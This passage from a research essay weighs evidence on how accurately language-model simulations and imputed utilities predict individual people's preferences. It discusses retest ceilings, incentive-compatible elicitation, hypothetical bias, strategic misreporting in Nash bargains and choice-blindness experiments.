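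The ceiling for a correlation with people's deviations is √S, and the ceiling for a squared correlation, such as de-meaned R², is S. The twins that Ahn and colleagues examined in Twin-2K-500 had a de-meaned R² of 5.28%, about 9% of the 61.2% ceiling.

Researchers can also raise the ceiling by asking people several times and predicting their average answer, because averaging cancels some of the noise. With a retest correlation of 0.61, the best possible correlation is 0.78 for a single answer, 0.87 for the average of two and 0.93 for the average of four. This requires more interviews, but it makes the check more precise and provides better human data for a bargain to use if the model fails.

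### Accuracy as a share of retest accuracy

The best-known ratio comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study of simulated Americans. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of 1,052 people for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later. A language model received each person's interview and answered as that person.

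The first version of the study reported that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The Decoder dropped that comparison when it reported that the agents predicted the answers "with 85% accuracy". *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, explains that the figure is not a raw agreement rate.

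The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives the raw figures for 150 core survey questions. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures. In the final column, 0% is the score for giving everyone the sample's most common answer, and 100% is the retest score.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of retest accuracy | Share of the distance from most common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
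| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% | Below zero |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on both and on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

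The ratio for the interview is 87%, close to the well-known 85%. But giving everyone the same answer already gives a ratio of 75%, so most of the ratio has nothing to do with the individual. The model with demographics reaches 76%, barely better than using no personal information.

The interview still closed half the gap between always giving the most common answer and matching people's own consistency, and adding survey answers closed two thirds of it. Park and colleagues also compared the simulations with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations built from demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Those built from the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. This is considerably better evidence of individual prediction than the mega-study found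 for older models.

Part of the gain comes from questions that the interview had more or less covered. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who says she is a full-time student has probably answered a question about whether she has a supervisor at work. This is a legitimate way to predict, and an interview meant to support a bargain should cover the outcomes being negotiated. But the 69.4% may not hold for outcomes the interview didn't cover.

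Having an interview mattered much more than its length. Randomly deleting 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7%. A shorter interview on the right subjects might well be as useful, though Park and colleagues did not test one.

They also corrected for people's inconsistency directly, using Charles Spearman's method, which divides the correlation between predictions and answers by the square root of the retest correlation, the ceiling derived above. The correction raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.74 for survey questions with ordered answers and from 0.76 to 0.82 for yes/no questions. If the corrected figures describe differences between people on the same question, as such correlations normally do, the simulations captured roughly half or more of the stable variation in those attitudes.

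Their correction also removes the model's own run-to-run inconsistency. This is too generous for an imputed utility, because any noise in the model's number directly affects the bargain. It makes little difference here, since correcting only for people's noise gives about 0.73 instead of 0.74 on the ordered questions, but with a less consistent model it could hide a serious problem.

Sometimes people's inconsistency does not explain the simulations' errors. In the economic games, participants' choices two weeks apart correlated 0.90, while the simulations' choices correlated between 0.45 and 0.57 with the participants' own. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone and 0.21 for participants' own retest. Participants were very consistent about how much money to share or keep, but the interviews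 did not help the model predict their choices.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, used the same kind of ratio when they released Twin-2K-500. Participants completed three rounds of questions a week apart. About two weeks after the third, they answered 88 of the earlier questions again, including classic experiments on biases in judgement and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. Participants saw the same version of each experiment both times, so differences between versions could not explain changes in their answers.

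Toubia and colleagues report that people's answers matched their earlier ones with an accuracy of 81.72%. The digital twins, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, scored 71.72%, or about 88% of this retest accuracy. Random guessing scored 59.17%, or 72% of retest accuracy.

Ahn and colleagues rebuilt this evaluation and added the item mean as a baseline. The twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, but the item mean reached 92.6%. This helps explain why Toubia and colleagues thought the twins promising while Peng and colleagues, in the mega-study, found that twins built from the same panel were poor at telling people apart. Predictions close to the average answer can score well on the ratio without correlating with differences between people on a single question.

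### What remains once the noise is gone

A low score could mean that people are too inconsistent to predict or that the model is missing something stable. The repeated answers in Twin-2K-500 allow a fairly direct test. Ahn and colleagues split the 61.2% of stable variation into two parts. The person signal is a person's tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people across all the questions. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of a person's answer to a particular question that neither the item mean nor their general tendency explains, such as Ana's unusual fondness for gardens.

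The person-by-item signal accounted for 54.8 of the 61.2 points, and the person signal for only 6.4. So about nine tenths of the stable variation was the kind that can affect a bargain.

The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only about 10% of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, which is about what the derivation predicts given the noise in a single answer. The twins therefore missed most of what people stably think about particular questions.

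The retest also shows whether inconsistency can explain why the model did so much better on policy questions than on others. The table gives percentage points of the variation in people's deviations within each set.

| Questions | Stable person-by-item signal | Recovered by the earlier answer | Recovered by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimates of the public's support for the same policies | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
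| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

On the policy questions, the model recovered roughly a quarter of the stable variation. On the other 29 questions, it recovered less than 1%, although nearly as much of the variation was stable, so people's inconsistency can't explain the difference. A retest on policy questions alone would have greatly overstated how well the model captures these people's preferences.

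The mega-study asked each question only once, so it has no ceiling of its own. Ahn and colleagues borrowed the 61.2% from Twin-2K-500 and calculated that the best twins recovered 9.0% of the stable person-by-item signal. Using the borrowed figure is a big assumption, because opinions about an unfamiliar advertisement may be less settled than answers to standard questionnaires. But the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on it. Even if only 30% of the variation in the mega-study were stable, the twins would have recovered only about a quarter of the signal.

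The difference between these figures and those of Park and colleagues doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem, because the two studies differ in too many ways. Park and colleagues used a much stronger model, long interviews and a survey about politics, religion and family, which are the kinds of subjects the interviews covered. Nobody has yet published the same split of stable signal for Claude Opus 5.5 on the Twin-2K-500 questions, which would be useful and inexpensive.

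### Why a retest can mislead

The ceiling is accurate only to the extent that repeated answers reflect preference and changes between answers are noise. But a repeated answer can reflect a stable bias, and a changed answer can reflect a real change in preference.

People sometimes change their minds for good reasons. If Ben buys a car between the two interviews, his new enthusiasm for parking reflects a real change in his preferences. Two answers aren't enough to tell a real change from a fluctuation, and a study that treats both as noise will set the ceiling too low and make the model look better than it is. Asking three or more times helps. If the changes are only noise, answers a week apart should agree no better than answers two months apart, whereas gradual change makes agreement fall as the gap grows.

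Stable averages don't show that individuals answered consistently. Toubia and colleagues asked participants twice, weeks apart, whether they would accept a vaccine that protects against a deadly flu but carries its own, smaller risk of death. The share who refused was 45.1% the first time and 44.8% the second. Support for deporting more people who were in the country illegally went from 45.4% to 45.1%. Nothing in those weeks moved everyone in the same direction, but many individuals could still have switched sides and cancelled each other out.

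In a bargain based on imputed utilities, it matters whether a person's answers fluctuate or she has changed her mind. If her answers fluctuate, it makes sense to ask again and average them. If she has changed her mind, averaging mixes her current view with one she has abandoned, so the estimate should come from a new interview.

Memory, by contrast, can make the ceiling too high, so the model looks worse than it is. Someone who remembers rating the playground 6 may write 6 again to seem consistent or to save effort. Any noise in the first answer then repeats in the second and looks stable. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the repeated questions a median of about four weeks apart and had seen some 500 questions in total, so few of them probably remembered a particular rating, though a vivid dilemma like the one about the vaccine would have been easier to remember. A longer gap reduces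 this problem but leaves more time for real change, so no single interval is right for every question.

#### Habits that look like preferences

Anything a person does every time counts as stable under this measure, whether or not it reflects what they want. For example, some people consistently avoid the ends of a scale or use mostly the ends, and a person who always picks the first option on a list would count as perfectly reliable.

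Some of these habits are harmless in a Nash bargain, which gives the same result even if all of Ben's ratings are twice as spread out as they should be. But a habit of answering only 0, 5 or 10 can change the winner. Suppose he truly values the playground at 6 and parking at 8, but rounds them to 5 and 10. The ratio between his gains rises from 1.33 to 2. He would probably round the same way next month, so the distortion would look like part of his preference in the retest.

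These habits also complicate a model's score. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that answers within a single simulated questionnaire were much less spread out than those within a real one (standard deviation 0.79 against 1.19). Some of that gap presumably reflects preferences the model missed, since people who care strongly about something say so. Some of it may be a failure to copy people's style of answering, which lowers the model's score without making its estimates less useful. A retest can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

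#### Moral choices that flip

The split into a stable part and noise also assumes that a stable part exists, which may not hold for moral choices. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) found that people do not always choose the same way when they face the same moral choice repeatedly.

Suppose a participant must choose which of two patients gets the only available kidney, a young man who drinks heavily or an older woman who doesn't. Over ten sessions, the participant picks the young man seven times. They may mildly prefer him, with some noise in their choices. Or they may be torn between two principles, helping whoever has the most years to gain and not rewarding risky behaviour, without a settled view of how to weigh them. If so, the 70% reflects which principle came to mind more often, and rewording the case could change it.

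A retest can't distinguish the woman with a mild preference from the woman who is torn, and neither can the fitted models that Ghafouri and colleagues criticise. In both cases, a model that predicts "the young man" every time does as well as any model could. That result is a fair assessment of the model when the preference is mild. When the woman is torn, the model still predicts her answers well but is a poor basis for a utility, because it has turned an unresolved conflict into a number.

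An elicitation could treat frequent flips as information about the person instead of discarding them. If someone reverses herself on a clause, it could report a range of utilities for that clause or ask her which considerations favor each answer. Her second answer might be no more stable than the first, but she and the other parties would at least know to give her numbers for that clause little weight.

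### Ceilings based on agreement between people

Some studies set the ceiling on a model's accuracy by how well different people agree with each other. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had two groups of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs on criteria such as typography, colour harmony and layout. The designers agreed more than chance would predict, but only moderately, about as much as people agree on sushi or films. None of the nine existing models tested agreed with the designers' majority more than 55% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' choices picked the preferred image of a pair 61.1% of the time, below the paper's "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%.

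Agreement between people is a reasonable ceiling if the aim is to learn a shared standard of good design. One designer's departure from the others is then mostly a nuisance, and a model of the shared standard can't match every designer when they disagree. With imputed utilities, the aim is to estimate how people differ. If half the residents of a street always want a garden and the other half always want parking, each resident agrees with their own earlier answer every time, but two residents picked at random agree about half the time. A model that flipped a coin for each resident would reach that ceiling.

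Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also include a ceiling that compares some real employees with others. Their score measures properties of the whole sample, such as how answers spread out, how they correlate and how they differ between demographic groups. If two employees with identical profiles swapped all their answers, the score would stay the same, even though every prediction about those two people might now be wrong.

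The variance figures that Ahn and colleagues publish for Twin-2K-500 show how far apart the two kinds of ceiling can be. If the item means are left in, two answers by the same person to the same question would correlate about 0.71, and the answers of two different people about 0.25. By the same reasoning as before, a model that gave everyone the exact item mean would correlate √0.25, or about 0.50, with people's answers. That is twice the correlation between two people's answers, even though the model would assign Ana and Ben identical utilities for the garden, the playground and the parking spaces.

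## Do the estimates agree with choices that have real consequences?

Holdouts and retests check stated answers against other stated answers. Someone can give the same answer every time she is asked and still act differently when the choice has real consequences. A model that predicted her answers perfectly would then be wrong about her choices, and neither check would reveal the error.

People lose nothing by answering a hypothetical question carelessly. Ana can say that she would give 200 dollars towards a garden without thinking about what else she would do with the money. If she had to act on her answer, a careless one would hurt her. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, add that a person's budget doesn't limit a hypothetical answer, and that people may answer strategically if they suspect the survey will influence prices.

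But payment alone doesn't guarantee honest answers. If a seller charges Ana whatever she says an item is worth to her, she should name a lower figure and keep the difference. Economists call a question format incentive-compatible when answering truthfully is in the respondent's interest, and designing one takes some care.

### Two ways to make honesty pay

One method is to ask many questions and pay out on a single one. Suppose Ana makes 13 choices between lotteries, and a computer then draws one question at random and plays out the lottery she picked. Question 5 offers 8 dollars for certain or a 50% chance of 20 dollars. Her answer to it affects her earnings only if question 5 is drawn, so she does best to treat every question as if it were the only one. Paying out all 13 would distort her answers, because wins on some lotteries would tend to offset losses on others, letting a cautious person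 take more risks.

The drawback is that little money is at stake in each question. If Ana picks a lottery worth 2 dollars less to her than the other, she loses about 15 cents on average.

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which three researchers published in 1964, measures willingness to pay directly. Say the item is a used bicycle:

1. Ana states the most she would pay for it.
2. A computer draws a price between 0 and 100 dollars, with every price equally likely.
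3. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the bicycle at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps her money and gets nothing.

The figure she states determines whether she buys, but not the price. Suppose the bicycle is really worth 40 dollars to her. If she states r, her average gain is (40r − r²/2) / 100.

| Value Ana states | Effect of the misstatement | Average gain (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
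| 20 | She misses good purchases at prices between 20 and 40 | 6.00 |
| 35 | She misses a few good purchases | 7.88 |
| 40 | None | 8.00 |
| 45 | She sometimes buys at a small loss | 7.88 |
| 60 | She buys at a loss at prices between 40 and 60 | 6.00 |
| 80 | Her losses cancel all her gains | 0.00 |

Telling the truth is her best strategy, but a misstatement of 5 dollars in either direction costs her only about 12 cents. The procedure therefore discourages large misstatements much more than small ones.

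### How much people overstate

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 77 studies that each measured both for the same consumer product, and found that hypothetical values were on average 21% higher. The gap was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods. Reviews focused on public goods, such as clean rivers, have found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two or three.

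It is less clear which question format reduces the bias. Many marketing researchers prefer indirect methods, which infer willingness to pay from choices among products that differ in price and other features. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that these methods overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. In *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) analysed 131 studies from environmental valuation, marketing, transport and medicine, and found that choice experiments, a similar format, were associated with a smaller bias. The studies covered different mixes of goods, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, a system does not eliminate the bias just by asking people to compare options instead of naming prices.

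A model that builds utilities from an interview relies on statements that have no real consequences, so it will probably reproduce their exaggerations. If it were tested on held-out answers that also had no real consequences, reproducing those exaggerations would improve its score.

People seem to overstate their values by a larger percentage for goods they value more, and this distorts a Nash bargain. Suppose Ana would really pay 60 dollars for a playground and 90 for a garden, but overstates the first by 10% and the second by 30%. Her stated values are then 66 and 117, so the ratio between her gains rises from 1.5 to about 1.8, and the bargain will give the garden too much weight. Overstating every value by the same percentage would do no harm, because multiplying all of Ana's gains by 1.21 doesn't change the bargain.

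### Thirteen lotteries and a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways of telling a language model what someone wants and scored both against choices with money at stake. They recruited American adults online between February and April 2026. Of the 296 who finished, they excluded six who gave the model useless instructions and 23 who pasted text into theirs, leaving 267.

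Each participant first chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, with one lottery plainly better. Five were hard, with close expected values or more possible outcomes. The other six tested for a well-known departure from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The theory implies that the person should still prefer the $30 option, but many people switch to the $40 one.

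Participants then spent at least a minute writing a prompt that told an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could see their own 13 choices as they wrote. Next they made 13 new choices, which were similar to the first set except that Ellis and Huang had multiplied the stakes by ten in two questions and slightly altered the others. Participants did not know that the new choices would serve as the benchmark, so they had no reason to match them to their prompts.

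Participants had a reason to take every step seriously, because their payment could depend on any of four sets of answers to the new questions: their own, those of an agent given only their 13 past choices, those of an agent given only their prompt, and those of whichever agent they had preferred. The computer drew one set, then one question from it, and paid out the lottery chosen in that answer. Participants earned 12 dollars on average, including a fixed 5 dollars.

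Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The match rate is the share of a person's new choices that an agent predicted correctly.

| What the prediction used | Match rate |
|---|---|
| A coin flip | 50% |
| The model with no information about the person | 65% |
| Two past choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 past choices | 73% |
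| All 13 past choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 past choices | 75% |

Two past choices worked as well as the written prompt if they came from the hard questions or from those that tested expected utility theory. Two choices from easy questions did not, presumably because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way.

The prompts fell short mainly because people struggled to describe what they wanted. When Claude wrote a prompt from someone's choices, an agent given that prompt did about as well as one given the choices themselves. Claude's prompts were also more than six times as long as people's own, and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often. So text can convey this kind of preference, but most people don't write the right text unaided. Systems that impute utilities from a short brief may therefore get them wrong.

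The economic model is a useful comparison because it is an imputed utility function. It describes a person's taste for risk with a single parameter and allows for random error in the choices. It did as well as the language model, and the two made the same prediction 80% of the time. A one-parameter model is hard to improve on in a narrow domain with a good theory, but no such theory exists for peace clauses.

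#### What 74% means

The 74% match rate is 9 points above the 65% that a model gets while knowing nothing about the person. Personal information added those 9 points when it came from choices, and 6 when it came from a prompt. The easy questions raise the totals, since the agents got 99% and 95% of them right but averaged roughly 70% and 66% on the other eleven.

Ellis and Huang do not compare their results with a guess that everyone makes the most common choice, which might do better than 65%. They also never asked a question twice in the same form, so there is no measure of how consistently people repeat their own choices (a test–retest ceiling) to compare with the 74%.

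We can still calculate how accurate a predictor could be at different levels of consistency. As with Ben's yes-or-no answers earlier, if a person picks the option she leans towards with probability q, she repeats her own answer with probability q² + (1 − q)², and the best possible predictor is right with probability q. The table gives the ceilings for three assumed levels of consistency and shows how far each agent got from the 65% baseline towards each ceiling.

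| If people repeated their own choices | Best possible match rate | Progress with past choices | Progress with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 95% | 30% | 20% |
| 80% of the time | 89% | 38% | 25% |
| 70% of the time | 82% | 54% | 36% |

These ceilings assume that every choice is equally unsteady. Some are surely steadier than others, which lowers the ceiling for any given level of consistency, so the agents probably did somewhat better than the table shows. But the same 74% could mean that the model captured about a third or just over half of what there was to learn about a person. Asking a few of the questions twice would have narrowed that down with little extra effort.

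#### When words and choices disagree

Results differed widely between participants, which the averages don't show. The agent with past choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants were not reliably better than chance at picking the agent that suited them.

Seeing past choices helped the agent most with people who departed from expected utility theory. For each extra departure in the first set of questions, the match rate was 4.1 points lower for the prompt agent, but only 2.6 points lower for the agent that saw past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people may have more complicated preferences, which show up in their choices even if they can't put them into words.

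Repeating the analysis with GPT-5.4 gave similar match rates. When an agent received both the prompt and the past choices, the two pointed to different lotteries in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4. Neither behaviour is an error, because following the prompt treats what people say as the target, while following the past choices treats what they do as the target. Anyone who swaps one model for another may change that target without noticing.

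### Other comparisons with paid choices

Park and colleagues had people play five economic games for real money, in which they decided how much to share with a stranger, whether to trust someone who could keep all the money, and whether to cooperate or defect. Interviews with the participants improved predictions of their survey answers but not of their choices in these games. A model can therefore pass a holdout test on attitudes and still fail to predict what the same people do with money.

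The 0.90 correlation cited earlier, between people's choices in the games two weeks apart, makes them look more consistent than they were within a single game. Park and colleagues calculate it for each person across the five games, so much of it reflects differences between the games. Their averaging method also gives great weight to people who answered identically both times. Within a single game, people's choices correlated only 0.44 between sessions, which puts the ceiling for a simulation's correlation with them at √0.44, or about 0.66. The choices of simulations built from interviews correlated 0.11 with those of the real participants. That is far below the ceiling, though the gap is smaller than the 0.90 figure would suggest.

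The simulations also stayed closer to the choice that earns the most money than real people did, and giving them more personal information did not fix this. A smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' choices was too generous instead. Its average error was slightly lower than that of guessing the average choice, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

Park and colleagues think interviews may capture people's values but not how people act on them when money and reputation are involved. Ellis and Huang's result is consistent with this, since the useful information in their study was past behaviour in nearly the same situation. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because one concerns risk and the other mostly fairness and trust.

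*Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three models, given detailed profiles of 522 Koreans, could predict what each person would pay for cultural goods under pay-what-you-want pricing. The models had difficulty predicting individual payments but reproduced group tendencies reasonably well. However, these payments are a poor measure of value because they reflect generosity as much as what the good is worth to the buyer. Someone who values a concert at 20 dollars can choose to pay only 5.

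Testing a model on simulated people avoids the problem of human inconsistency. In *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) set the preferences of artificial customers, generated 25 investment choices for each, and asked GPT-4 for recommendations. GPT-4 learned to recommend safer portfolios to customers who disliked risk, but it showed little sign of learning disappointment aversion, a tendency to give extra weight to results that are worse than expected. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the design is still useful because the true preferences are known.

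It is unclear whether some comparisons test the estimates against real behaviour. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAI models with the lottery choices of about 1,300 people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. The models were given only each person's demographics and city, and they were more cautious than the people. The paper describes its data as coming from stated preference surveys, so the lottery choices are not the same kind of evidence as paid ones. Kim and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 without any customer data took more risk than the average person. A model's default attitude to risk evidently depends on the model and the task, and it will affect any utility estimated from little personal data.

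### What paid choices get wrong

A mismatch between an estimate and a paid choice doesn't automatically count against the estimate. Paid choices are noisy, as the 0.44 shows, and a rule that in theory rewards truthful answers works only if people understand it. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, a participant who wrongly believes she will pay the figure she states has a reason to state less than she is willing to pay. *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites a report that the procedure failed with inexperienced participants and an argument that it is not necessarily incentive-compatible even for ordinary goods.

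People may also not know enough about the thing they are pricing. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) proves that the procedure can fall short when people do not yet know how good a product is. Most parties to a new agreement are in that position, so even a truthful figure from them is uninformed.

Drawing one question at random also has a weakness. With 13 questions, Ana's choice in question 5 is a choice between two larger lotteries, each with a 12 in 13 chance that another question is drawn instead. Expected utility theory implies that this shared part should not affect her choice. But three quarters of Ellis and Huang's participants departed from the theory at least once in the first set of questions, and in some of these departures they were swayed by a part that both options shared. The method may still work for these people if they consider each question in isolation, as its designers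 hope, but the theory no longer guarantees that it will.

Budgets also distort paid choices. Suppose Ben has 200 dollars to spare, and one outcome is worth 300 dollars to him and another 900. He can pay at most 200 for either, so his payments make them look equal. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest budgets as a reason why hypothetical bias grows with a product's value. If so, part of the gap between unpaid and paid answers comes from people accurately reporting values they can't afford to pay, rather than exaggerating. For use in a bargain, Ben's unpaid answers might then preserve the spacing of his utilities better than his payments do.

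Even decisions made for real money can contradict each other. Gamblers in the Las Vegas casino experiment chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, so no utility function could match both decisions. A researcher who had collected only the choices would have given a lower score to a model that agreed with the prices.

Choices in small lotteries are also weak evidence of what people want from policy. Predicting whether someone takes 8 dollars for certain shows that a model has learned something about her caution with small sums, but it shows almost nothing about how much she values a school in her own language or the return of confiscated land. Those outcomes are large and shared with other people, and many people would find it offensive to put a price on them. Ellis and Huang acknowledge the related problem that when stated and chosen preferences differ, for example because people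 favour the present or want to look good, it may be unclear which ones are true.

### Outcomes that nobody can pay out

The life stories in the study by Abdel Haq and colleagues had to be hypothetical because an experimenter cannot assign someone an early death. A peace clause also cannot be assigned to one person, since it applies to everyone or to no one.

Shared outcomes are hard to value even when money could buy them. If the neighbours fund their garden by voluntary contributions, Ana benefits whether or not she pays. She may value it at 60 dollars, contribute nothing and hope that others will cover the cost. Her real payment would understate the garden's value to her, while her answer to a hypothetical question would probably overstate it.

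For public goods, economists therefore often rely on consequentiality, the respondent's belief that her answer may affect the result. Suppose the city proposes to build the garden and charge every household 40 dollars, but only if a majority votes yes. Ana values the garden at 60 dollars. If her vote is decisive, voting yes gains her 20 dollars and voting no gains her nothing. If it isn't decisive, her vote makes no difference. So her best answer is yes, and at a charge of 80 dollars it would be no. She only needs to believe that her vote might be decisive and that she would have to pay if the proposal passed. If she believes that voting yes could get the garden built but that she would never have to pay, yes is her best answer at any price. If she believes that nobody will act on the answers, she gains nothing from either answer.

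A survey can apply this logic by truthfully telling people that officials will see the results and may act on them. Penn and Hu found that consequentiality reduced hypothetical bias, as did cheap talk (warning people about the bias before they answer) and follow-up questions about how certain they are. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story* reports that consequentiality cut the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 95%. But the article describes consequentiality as stressing the value of honest responses, which is looser than the economists' definition, and the 95% is an average over many kinds of goods. The figure therefore doesn't show that a sentence about officials would remove 95% of the bias from an interview about a peace agreement.

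The systematic review *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* lists a 2006 study by Robert Johnston that used a binding public referendum to validate survey answers. The same design could test imputed utilities, but ballots are normally secret, so a referendum can check the estimated share of people who favour a proposal but not the estimate for any individual.

Telling people that their answers count also encourages honesty only if the decision rule gives them no reason to misreport, and a Nash bargain does give them one. In the earlier example, Ana's gains were 9 for a garden, 6 for a playground and 1 for parking, while Ben's were 2, 6 and 10. The playground wins with a product of 36. If Ana claims that the playground is worth only 2 to her, its product falls to 12 and the garden, which she prefers, wins with 18. She has more reason to distort her answers if she is more confident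 that they count.

A better test would offer the parties two complete agreements, hold a binding majority vote, and record each person's vote with their consent. With only two options, nobody gains by voting against their own preference. The researcher could then compare each vote with the agreement that the person's imputed utilities rank higher. If a vote on the whole agreement is impossible, the researcher might run a smaller test, for example by asking people to choose between a donation to a garden fund and one to a playground fund, then carrying out one choice at random. The donation is real, but the stakes are much lower than in the full agreement.

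## Why not ask people whether the estimate is right?

Showing Ana her numbers and asking whether they are right is simpler than running a lottery or a binding vote. It takes minutes, and it works for outcomes that nobody can deliver. If the target is what she would endorse, it is also the most direct measure.

Ana has more authority over her own preferences than any outside measure does. If a model gives parking a 1 and she says it should be a 5, a researcher would need a very good reason to keep the 1. She can also spot omissions. Suppose the interviewer never asked about her mother, who can visit only by car. Held-out answers from the same interview would probably miss this too, but Ana might notice the omission when she saw the low number for parking, and her correction would improve the estimate.

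People also seem to like being asked. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about ways of tailoring AI systems to them, and respondents were more favourable towards methods that ask for their preferences than towards methods that infer them from chat history, demographics or psychological profiles. That is a good reason to give the parties to a bargain a say, though it doesn't show that doing so makes the estimates more accurate.

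As described earlier, parties to a Nash bargain can gain by misreporting when they are asked to correct an estimate. Asking them to approve it is also unreliable, because people often approve things that are wrong.

### Defending choices they never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand and a hidden second card to give the participant the face they had turned down instead.

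Participants noticed at the time that the faces had been swapped in 13% of cases. Including people who mentioned it only in the interview afterwards, the figure was no higher than 26%. The rest explained a choice they had not made, and some gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

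People can fail to notice that their choice has been swapped when choosing by taste or smell, as well as when choosing between faces. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas after people had chosen between them. People detected at most a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

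Opinions are closer to what a bargain needs. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. The experimenter then asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a slip of paper had peeled off the form, reversing the meaning of two statements. For example, if someone had agreed that the state should be forbidden from mass surveillance of e-mail, the form now showed them agreeing that it should be permitted.

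Participants corrected 47% of the reversals or said afterwards that they had noticed them, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. The more strongly participants had agreed or disagreed, the more likely they were to correct a reversal. This is encouraging because errors about strongly held views matter most in a bargain. But participants still missed 31% of the reversals when their original answer was at the very end of the scale.

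The experiment most similar to asking people to approve a model's summary took place before the 2010 Swedish election. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked people about 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that leaned the other way and stuck it over the original, altering about seven answers per person. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 53% of participants corrected at least one. The experimenter then added up the sheet with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposite political camp.

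Participants had little reason to doubt the total because it followed from answers they had already accepted. Something similar could happen if Ana approved a model's weights one by one and then accepted whatever ranking they produced. Asking people how sure they are of their views wouldn't help much either, because participants who called themselves politically certain or engaged were no better at noticing the alterations.

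### Not noticing, or not mentioning it

Researchers now dispute whether people in these experiments fail to notice the swaps. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer, and swapped the result in 8 of 30 rounds. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but after the researchers explained the trick, they picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet and wrongly picked only 3% of the others.

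Ten participants never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Others said they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Participants' pupils also widened when a swapped picture appeared, even if they said nothing. The evidence was weaker in a second experiment with faces, where 23 people identified 43% of the swapped pairs afterwards and wrongly picked 9% of the others. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so some of the people in the 2005 study may not have known about the swaps.

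Whether people speak up depends on how plausible a mistake seems. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) staged a computer crash, which an actor playing the researcher fixed either confidently or ineptly. On the next swap, 44% of participants who had seen the inept researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had seen the confident one and 13% of those who had seen no crash. The study had only 77 participants, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant one swap later.

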